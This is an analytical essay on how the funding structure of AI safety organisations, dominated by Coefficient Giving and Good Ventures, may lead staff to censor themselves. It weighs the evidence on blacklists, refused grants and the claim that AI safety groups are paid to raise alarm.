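# Institutional incentives in AI safety organisations: how funding and employment affect what staff can say

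## Who funds AI safety work and who employs the people doing it

AI safety is research, testing and campaigning that aims to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the possible loss of human control over AI systems. Most people who do this full time work for nonprofits funded by donations or for the companies that build the systems, though some work for universities and government institutes. They also write much of what the public reads about how dangerous AI is and which companies behave responsibly, so readers have reason to ask who pays them and what they would risk by publishing something unwelcome.

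The term "AI safety organisation" covers any nonprofit, outside evaluator, grantmaker or company team whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from advanced AI. One of the first was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and that its staff turned to the dangers of such AI around 2005. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building human-level AI, to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor.

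MIRI today is mainly an advocacy organisation, a group that argues publicly for a policy or a view of AI risk, whether or not it also does research. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, is another. Redwood Research and Epoch AI are research nonprofits. Redwood works on ways to keep control of AI models that try to subvert their safeguards, and Epoch publishes data on the pace of AI progress. METR is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests companies' models or reviews their safety claims. Grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and Longview Philanthropy, decide or advise on which groups receive charitable money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, whose members are ordinary company employees and the best paid people in the field. In Coefficient Giving's *2025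 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that some people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that Coefficient will not match it.

### One dollar, from Facebook shares to a payroll

The money Epoch pays a researcher may have begun as Facebook stock. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune through a foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple rely on Coefficient, which they co-founded, to find recipients. They retain some control. Both sit on the four-person board of the company that employs Coefficient's grantmakers, and Tuna chairs that board, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. In 2025 they also covered the organisation's running costs, according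 to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, so the grantmakers' salaries came from them too.

At Coefficient Giving, a grant investigator is the first person who can stop a grant. The investigator talks to the nonprofit and may decide not to proceed. Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* describes the next steps. An investigation usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case for senior colleagues, any of whom may object. This review has become lighter as the sums have grown. According to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post by Coefficient staff, says a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first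 year.

After approving a grant, Coefficient Giving recommends it to the body that will pay it, often the Good Ventures Foundation or a charity that holds money on the donors' behalf. That body makes its own legal checks and can refuse, but in practice two or three people at Coefficient make the final decision. Coefficient reports that over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approved were funded, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

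Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), however, says that Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and gives some conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example. Since almost no proposals are dropped at the final stage, these refusals presumably come earlier, when grantmakers already have a good idea of what the couple won't fund. Coefficient can then take the proposal to one of its other donors.

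After a nonprofit receives a grant, its executive director and board decide whom to hire, keep and promote. Coefficient asks most grantees only for a call or a form every six months or so, not a formal report. Its next real chance to stop funding the nonprofit comes when the grant runs out, because a renewal requires a new investigation.

How much freedom the nonprofit has in the meantime depends on the grant's terms. A restricted grant pays for a named project. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee with restricted money must return whatever it has not spent or committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension, and must take significant changes of plan to its programme officer. General support, also called unrestricted funding, leaves those choices to the nonprofit's leaders. They can start a project that the funder would not have picked, while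 a director who relies on project grants has to persuade a funder to back each project.

Epoch AI has received both project funding and general support. Its *Funders* page lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a tracker of data centres and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. The second sum is almost exactly a third of the $68 million, three-year renewal that Coefficient announced in September, so it looks like the first of three yearly instalments. A multi-year grant like this lets staff plan and postpones the next awkward conversation with the funder for years, provided the later instalments are unconditional. It also raises the stakes of that conversation. The renewal is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch over the previous four years, and an organisation that triples its staff on one grant has three times as many salaries to cover if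 the grant ends.

Epoch lists about $50.1 million in dated donations with amounts attached since 2022, and $47.8 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. The true share is somewhat lower because the total leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no amount listed, and contract work for companies and governments. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source, but Epoch gets far more than that from Coefficient.

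### The size of the main sources

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These commitments may take years to be paid out. Most of Coefficient's money still comes from its founding couple. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and it reports that a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

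The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most useful compilation for comparing funders. It combines funders' announcements with its author's own estimates.

| Funder | Main source of the money | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Several large donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
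| Macroscopic Ventures | Own funds | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | none | $250m |

With the smaller funders in the digest added, Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and 55% of the projected 2026 total. Both percentages are rough. The Longview figure for 2026 doubles the growth that Longview reported for the first half of the year. Its 2025 figure probably includes other causes, since *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for one of its funds, describes nuclear weapons work as part of the more than $50 million directed by then. Total funding for the field is also uncertain. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 to $15 billion, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies a field of $450 to $750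 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would have been 22% to 37%. Part of the gap may come from policy grants that the $168 million leaves out. Coefficient is the largest funder on any count, but its share ranges from about a third to two thirds depending on what is included.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the next most important funder for many small groups, and he chooses grants differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decides how far to defer to each recommender and makes final adjustments. According to the Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part that year and the round totalled $34.9 million. Nearly $10 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Matching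 pledges made up $1.4 million of MIRI's $1.6 million award and $428,000 of METR's $548,000. Such pledges make recipients less dependent on Tallinn, since they must also raise money from other donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has not grown as Coefficient has. It has distributed between about $18 million and $42 million a year since 2021, according to the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and it expects to distribute $20 to $40 million in 2026. Coefficient's AI safety commitments were about seven times as large as the fund's grants in 2024, and will be more than thirty times as large in 2026 if both forecasts hold.

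Companies and governments give less in grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, announced just over $5 million for 11 recipients, including the evaluator Apollo Research (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Companies and governments also buy work from organisations such as Epoch, whose clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and a British government department. The companies' main contribution is surely the wages of their own safety staff, which the totals above exclude. Governments, too, matter mainly as employers, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

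### Money from AI company shares

Coefficient's money comes mostly from a social media fortune. The next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that AI safety organisations assess. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other employees have promised shares that could be worth billions, and the company has said it will match their donations (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

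A widely used figure for the co-founders' pledge, $37.8 billion, comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer is a news outlet whose primary funder is Coefficient). It rests on an estimate by Forbes that each co-founder holds about 1.8% of the company, and on the $380 billion valuation of February 2026. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close and nearer $1 trillion by 28 November. The sum is short:

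- Share of the company pledged: 7 × 1.8% × 80% = 10.08%
- At $380 billion: about $38.3 billion (Transformer rounded each founder's part to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven)
- At $1.76 trillion: about $177 billion
- At $1 trillion: about $101 billion

The 1.8% is the least reliable figure here, because new shares issued since February will have diluted the founders' holdings. If each founder now holds 1.5%, the last figure drops to $84 billion. At the same $1 trillion valuation, the company's 5% would be worth about $50 billion if it refers to all outstanding shares. The company may meet its employee matching promise out of that 5%, so adding the matching on top could count the same shares twice.

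The OpenAI Foundation already has its endowment. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that a quarter of that will go to AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible for the AI safety portion.

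Much of this wealth will go to global health or other causes, some of it may never arrive, and nobody has to honour a pledge on a timetable. Even so, a small share would change the field. If the Anthropic co-founders gave away a tenth of their $101 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient's whole AI safety budget for 2026. TNW infers that budgets for scrutinising AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices. This would be true of any group that came to rely on gifts from Anthropic's staff, though it is not yet true of Coefficient's grantees, whose money comes mainly from Facebook stock. Some groups will not take such gifts. METR, for example, declines money from AI companies and their executives.

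### Conflicts of interest, and whom a criticism is aimed at

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not they act on it. Such ties are common in a field this small. Siméon Campos, co-author of the history cited above, founded SaferAI, a nonprofit to which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 in 2025. Two of the six recommenders on the fund's main panel that year, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which had applied for funding. The main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while a separate panel that included neither of them recommended $1.56 million. These amounts are consistent with the two having stood aside from the main panel's decision on MIRI. They still had a conflict of interest, which is a reason to examine the decision but does not show that it was biased.

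People self-censor when they withhold a view because they expect bad consequences from stating it. This can happen without a threat or a contract, and it leaves almost no evidence. A Redwood researcher who never criticises Coefficient may be holding back or may think Coefficient does its job well, and the two look the same from outside.

The risk a researcher takes by criticising someone depends heavily on the target. If a researcher at a donor-funded nonprofit criticises OpenAI, their salary is safe because OpenAI does not pay it, but the nonprofit may lose a contract or access to OpenAI's models. If the same researcher criticises Coefficient, they put the nonprofit's next grant renewal at some risk, along with the jobs of colleagues who did not agree to take that risk. Criticising their own executive director is a more personal risk, because the director sets their pay, can fire them and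 will write their reference for the next job. For a member of OpenAI's safety team, a public complaint about either the company or their boss is a complaint about their own employer.

An organisation's willingness to criticise one target is therefore poor evidence that its staff are free to criticise another. For example, an advocacy organisation can regularly denounce AI companies with its donors' approval while its staff keep quiet about how its leaders manage it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that "being a funder comes with unusual challenges to gathering feedback". It directs complaints about ethical or professional violations by its staff or grantees to EthicsPoint, an outside service that accepts anonymous complaints.

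## Dependence on a few funders and the pressure nobody states

A funder can influence what a nonprofit publishes without ever asking for a change. The argument that this happens in AI safety has four premises:

1. A few funders supply most of the money.
2. They can withdraw it without giving reasons.
3. Grantees, who have no reasons to go on, guess what displeases the funder.
4. Grantees adjust what they say to fit the guess.

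If all four are true, staff will censor themselves even though nobody has threatened them. The evidence is weaker for the later ones. Grant records show that the money comes from a few funders, and the largest donor has explained why he withholds reasons. The evidence for the guessing comes mainly from forum posts by people who know the funders, and there is very little evidence that staff change what they say.

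Coefficient Giving supplies between a third and two thirds of AI safety philanthropy, mostly with money from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. How much a nonprofit relies on Coefficient depends on who else would pay for its work. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient handles AI governance grants, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that Coefficient's staff also advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. He said that in a year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from these donors, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He added that these donors decline most of Coefficient's recommendations.

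Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought this was too optimistic. Lightcone is the nonprofit behind LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. He replied in the same thread that at least 95% of the giving Coefficient influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said that was untrue, particularly for his own team, and Habryka allowed that the share might be much lower in AI governance. By 2025 other donors supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed. That helps groups those donors like, but to a newcomer the field can still seem to have only one funder. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the field's finances, the founder of Coordinal Research described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million.

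### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Habryka, citing the foundation's website, wrote that it gave about $600 million a year on Coefficient's advice, so the cuts would be worth less than $30 million a year. The foundation also stopped expanding into new causes by default.

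Good Ventures did not name the areas. It explained that its leaders had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect on the value of their work, and that Good Ventures, not Coefficient's staff, was responsible for it. A nonprofit could therefore satisfy its grant investigator, deliver everything it had promised and still lose its funding because two donors wanted to narrow their focus.

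Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He warned that his staff would now face a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' time. He named one area the foundation would not enter, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, and left readers to work out the others. A writer from Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, reported that the foundation had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. That funding had supported much of the nonprofit's output for 18 months. Another donor agreed to fund its insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding.

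Moskovitz then spent hours answering questions in public and explained frankly why he would not give more detail. He wrote that more information gave critics more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". He objected when readers reduced his reasons to public relations. Each area also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he thought were scarcer than money.

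One of Moskovitz's examples was Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Boudin, though the grant was for unrelated work. Many people in the city held Moskovitz and his wife responsible for Boudin anyway, although Moskovitz had not voted for him, and a public clarification barely helped. Moskovitz also wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up and discover he had paid for the platform of somebody he loathed.

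A donor is entitled to feel that way, and few people would keep funding a platform they found repellent. But a grantee that hosts events or runs a forum now knows that its choice of speakers can matter to the donor, and it does not know which speakers he would object to.

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was loosening the restrictions. It would consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. Coefficient would judge the newly admitted policy work case by case for the time being, so applicants still had no written rules on what qualified.

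### Habryka's unstated blacklist

Habryka's complaint was that the announcement misdescribed the policy. If a funder leaves an area, he argued, a group that works in several areas should still be able to get money for the others. According to him, Coefficient was instead refusing whole organisations because of their association with certain ideas or people. His list of disqualifying areas had five entries:

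- building the "rationality" community, the movement around LessWrong that tries to improve people's reasoning
- the moral status of digital minds
- the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates
- human genetic engineering and reproductive technology
- anything politically right-leaning

He named Lightcone and two educational programmes, SPARC and ESPR, among those affected. He said several Coefficient staff had confirmed the rule to him. A group that did any work in one of these areas was usually ineligible, with occasional exceptions if that work was a small fraction of what it did.

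Moskovitz conceded much of this. He said that he had first tried to remove troublesome grants one by one, but could not predict when making a grant whether he would regret it, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it did more good than harm. He rejected any suggestion of lying, and Habryka replied that he did not believe Moskovitz or Coefficient had a history of it.

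The parts of Habryka's account that go beyond the list bear most directly on speech. He wrote that a grantee must avoid saying weird or controversial things, annoying Coefficient's potential allies or straining Moskovitz's relationships. He said Coefficient would never state these conditions, and a group that didn't pick up on them would receive less and less funding. According to Habryka, grantees could criticise OpenAI freely, because Coefficient had no goodwill left there after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. He considered criticism of Anthropic slightly risky, chiefly if the critic said that the company was harmful or should stop.

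Habryka labelled the account speculative. He was confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects where people have less reason to hide their motives. He has a grievance, since Coefficient had stopped funding everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, but he also has years of direct dealings with the grantmakers and little left to lose by talking. He overstated the case at least once, writing that nobody he credited with shaping the field could still get Coefficient's money, then conceding that the researcher Carl Shulman probably could.

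He was partly right about politics. In his November 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work "to several funders". A reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures and asked what to infer. Muehlhauser's reply made public the largest restriction on political work in the field. He confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and denied that they excluded everything slightly right of centre. He also said that the main shortage was good proposals, since other donors had millions of dollars available for such work.

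| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures cut areas for reasons other than the value of the work | Good Ventures' announcement | Documented |
| It would not fund digital minds or some right-of-centre AI policy | Berger and Muehlhauser | Documented, later relaxed |
| Work in one excluded area could cost a group all its funding | Habryka, citing staff; Moskovitz's "broad strokes" | Partly corroborated |
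| Anything even slightly right of centre was ineligible | Habryka | Denied by Muehlhauser |
| Grantees lose money for controversial or unwelcome speech | Habryka | Inference |

Muehlhauser also made a general point that supports the four-premise argument, perhaps more than he intended. He wrote that a refusal "says nothing about why" and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. He meant to reassure people, but his remark also confirms that applicants do guess at the reasons. A group that wrongly infers a rule against speaking may keep just as quiet as it would if the rule existed.

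### Two advocates who blame the grantmakers

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, complained that funders preferred research to advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He argued that such teams would find research easier to appreciate, and that their friendships with researchers might tilt them further towards it. He did not allege a conspiracy, or that his group had been punished for anything it had said.

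Green-Lowe's stronger argument was that AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most governance applications. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where applicants could see the scoring rules in advance and everyone saw the final scores. A rehousing programme might earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. By contrast, he wrote, he never learned what Coefficient thought his group should achieve for $2 million in terms of meetings with officials, press coverage or edits to bills. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but none of these changed his conclusion.

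Reductions in the risk of catastrophe are harder to count than apartments, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that AI governance provides little feedback on what works. A points system could therefore reward whatever is easiest to count. He would let grantmakers overrule the score if they wrote down why, which partly answers that objection. With a written score, refused applicants would also have less need to guess why they were turned down.

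Muehlhauser had already said that Coefficient favoured research because it was unsure how large the risks were, which ones mattered most and what would reduce them. It had therefore put most of its money in the field into training people and producing basic knowledge. An advocate can think that strategic judgement badly wrong without suspecting the grantmakers' motives. Coefficient had also paid for some advocacy, including work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

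Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, makes a harsher accusation. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that Coefficient would not fund her group "for political reasons". Transformer reported that she has also accused Coefficient of refusing because it serves Anthropic's interests. These are different charges, since a donor who fears partisan retaliation might avoid a protest group without caring how Anthropic fares.

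Coefficient's co-founder is married to Anthropic's president, so the suspicion has some basis, but Elmore has published no document or remark from a grantmaker that ties the refusal to the company. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient's grantees regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed. If so, opposing Anthropic's interests cannot be enough to disqualify an applicant. Coefficient may have refused because it believes street protest and calls for a halt are ineffective or harmful, or because it thought the application was weak. There is no more direct evidence for these explanations than for Elmore's.

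The dominant funder's refusal limited how fast PauseAI US could grow but did not silence the group, which found money elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 from the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Elmore has said that having several funders makes her group healthier than most charities that depend on Coefficient.

### What a refusal can prove

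Coefficient turns down the vast majority of proposals, so a single rejection is weak evidence that it is punishing a critic. Suppose a funder rejects 90% of new applicants on ordinary grounds. If it also punished every critic, it would reject 100% of them, so a critic's rejection would be only about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without punishment. A reader who began with a 20% suspicion of punishment should raise it to about 22%.

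Refused renewals are more informative. Suppose a funder normally renews nine grants in ten, but always refuses a critic it wants to punish. A critic's refusal is then ten times as likely if the funder is punishing them (100% against 10%), and it raises the same 20% suspicion to about 71%. These rates are invented for illustration, and the 2024 withdrawal shows how they can mislead. When a funder leaves a whole area, nearly everyone in it loses their grant, critics or not, so the loss is almost no evidence of what any of them had published.

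An internal assessment written before the criticism appeared would be better evidence, because it would show whether the grantmaker already thought the work poor. If several critics lost renewals while similar groups that had kept quiet did not, that would point towards punishment. Other funders' opinions help a little, but a funder that shares the applicant's politics is a poor judge of quality. The Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US is weak evidence for this reason, since the institute also wants to slow AI development. Coefficient could settle much of the question by publishing how often it renews grants to its critics and to other grantees. Its public database lists grants but not failed applications.

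Redwood Research's case shows how easily a change in funding can look like a punishment for falling out of favour. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the nonprofit's revenue fell 99.8%, from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood had received about $25 million from Coefficient over the years, but Habryka guessed, with much uncertainty, that it could no longer get Coefficient's money if it tried.

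Accounting rules could also explain the same filing. A nonprofit that uses accrual accounting records an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. One large grant can therefore produce a year of very high revenue followed by one with almost none, while the organisation pays salaries from the bank as planned. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for a little over two years at that rate. The filing lists no donor who stopped giving, and nobody has identified a criticism that might have lost Redwood funding.

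The figures also need care. The essay gives Redwood's assets as falling from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. If those years were 2023 and 2024, the sums are as follows:

- Opening assets plus revenue: $12m + $10m = $22m
- Less closing assets: $22m − $6.5m = $15.5m spent over the two years
- Less 2024 spending: $15.5m − $2.9m = $12.6m spent in 2023

Redwood would have had to cut its spending by more than three quarters in a single year. That is possible, but one of the numbers may be wrong, or the assets may have fallen for some other reason. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is careless elsewhere, reporting $336 million both as Coefficient's AI safety funding since 2017 and as its total funding for all causes since 2011.

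An organisation with two years of reserves and no new grants has good reason to think about its next application. Even if no funder has threatened it, its director can realise that funders might read a critical post before then.

### Whether grantees hold back

People rarely announce what they decided not to publish, so the direct evidence of self-censorship is mostly anecdotal. A LessWrong user who wrote a post calling Coefficient untrustworthy on AI safety later admitted to having almost kept quiet for fear of social repercussions. The user then stayed off the site for three days, anxious about the response. Another participant in the argument over Good Ventures declined to identify sources because that might reveal who ran an anonymous account. Both still spoke, and the first feared angry readers rather than the loss of a grant.

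After Habryka described how people at Coefficient felt about the cuts, Moskovitz conceded that on this reading "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it, and his willingness to acknowledge it suggests that he did not want to keep people quiet. He was relying on Habryka's impression of the staff, so his reply does not independently confirm the effect.

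Surveys of charities in other fields suggest fear of funders can be widespread. For *Silencing Dissent* (2004), Sarah Maddison, Richard Denniss and Clive Hamilton surveyed about 290 Australian non-government organisations. Roughly nine in ten respondents thought organisations risked losing their funding if they dissented from government policy. About three quarters thought the government was pressing charities to align their public statements with its policy.

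Those percentages don't carry over to AI safety. The funder in the Australian survey was a government with policies to defend, and charities with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The questions were also about organisations in general, and a director can believe that dissenters risk their funding and still publish whatever she likes. But the survey does support the claim that organisations dependent on a funder fear losing its money if they dissent, which the AI safety anecdotes alone could not support.

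Some grantees nevertheless criticise their funder or people close to it. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental matters, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. He also said that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in official communications, and that he wished this happened more often. When readers doubted him, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. Habryka pointed out that the examples included journalists at *Future Perfect*, a section of the news site Vox, which Coefficient had never funded. Muehlhauser corrected the mistake and named another critic who had received a grant.

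Transformer's coverage of Coefficient, its primary funder, is a better test of whether grantees can criticise their funders than grantees' criticism of AI companies. In one article, Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, which editors worried about having their funding renewed could easily have left out. The article also reported the view of the philosopher Leif Wenar and others that advisers like Coefficient are less well informed than they think, warned of groupthink among the nonprofits that monitor AI companies, and disclosed that Coefficient funds Transformer.

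Habryka's best guess is that criticising Coefficient harms a grantee a little, and that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz personally harms a grantee more. He may be right, but neither he nor Green-Lowe nor Elmore has identified a grant that Coefficient cancelled because of something the grantee published.

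## Whether money changes opinions or goes to people who already hold them

A funder can shape what a field says by hiring people who already agree with it, even if it never cancels a grant. This is called a selection effect. For example, a funder might have money for 20 jobs in a field of 100 researchers, 50 of whom are worried about AI. If it prefers worried applicants and hires 18 of them and two others, 90% of its staff will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind.

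Influence can produce the same result. Suppose the funder hires 20 of the 100 at random and gets ten worried researchers and ten sceptics. Over the next few years, eight of the sceptics start saying that they are worried too, because of the salary, their colleagues or a sense that doubts are unwelcome, so again 18 of the 20 say they are worried.

The reader should respond differently in the two cases. Under selection, each worried researcher is as credible as before, since she would have said the same thing without the job. The 90% figure is misleading, though, because it reflects the funder's preference, while opinion among the original 100 is still evenly split. The 48 sceptics without jobs also have less time to write, so the reader will meet more arguments from the worried side and should look for the sceptics' arguments. Under influence, what each researcher says is also less reliable.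 All ten of the worried recruits say they are worried, but so do eight of the ten sceptics, so their statements are little evidence of what any of them would have concluded without the job.

Researchers can at least partly distinguish between money changing staff opinions and money going to people who already held them by comparing what the same people said before and after the money arrived. A survey of the staff is not enough to make this distinction.

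Choosing which scientists to fund can mislead the public even if every scientist stays sincere. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies pick scientists whose views already suit them and then leave those scientists alone. The chosen scientists publish more and win promotion, which gives their views more prestige and can shift the balance of opinion in the field.

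### The charge that safety groups are paid to alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread of warnings about AI that drew more than 170 million views. In the backlash that followed, the main accusation against AI safety groups was that they make their living from fear. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

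A nonprofit founded on the view that AI is dangerous has a financial incentive to keep that view, because it will struggle to raise money if it concludes that AI is safe. Some groups also pay others to spread their warnings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), everything on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. The creators whom safety groups approach tend to be science educators or people who already post about AI. The groups seem more to be choosing people who already hold their views than paying people to change their minds, though the payments clearly bring them a larger audience.

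The accusers' totals are much weaker evidence. The *New York Post*, relying on a report by the Bull Moose Project, wrote that a network of "doomers" around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive, with good reason. The $37.8 billion is identical to Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to charity of every kind. Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2024 through 2026 come to about $1.5 billion even if it meets its forecast for this year, so most of the $5.9 billion presumably went to other causes, such as global health.

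In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) made the narrower charge that a public relations firm had been working for Coxon, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If so, Coxon was not fully candid about his publicity, but his warnings could still be correct. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

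The history of the field is also evidence against the idea that money created the worry about AI. MIRI's staff turned to the dangers of AI around 2005, when Facebook was about a year old and Moskovitz had no fortune to give away. Later funding cannot have caused those beliefs, though it may well have affected whose beliefs spread. Anyone whose main aim was to be paid for worrying about AI would also earn more at an AI company.

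However, a group that held its convictions before it received funding can still exaggerate a finding just before a fundraising drive. A director who sincerely believes in the danger can choose the most alarming of several accurate headlines.

### Who pays the accusers

Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that much of the backlash came from people with financial or political interests at stake. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns over AI companies' conduct, and published his analysis in its outlet, Model Republic. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the claim that alarm about AI is bought and paid for. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking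 the evaluator METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Each attack became much more frequent just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced many of the posts to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

Johnston's method can't show that anybody coordinated the posts, because he searched for a narrative and then looked at who was repeating it, with no comparison group. A thread seen as widely as Coxon's would have set off many arguments at once even without a planned response. Investors who expect regulation to hurt them probably disliked it before anyone suggested a tweet, so selection can explain much of this too. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also found heavy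 posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who dismiss fear of AI as industry hype.

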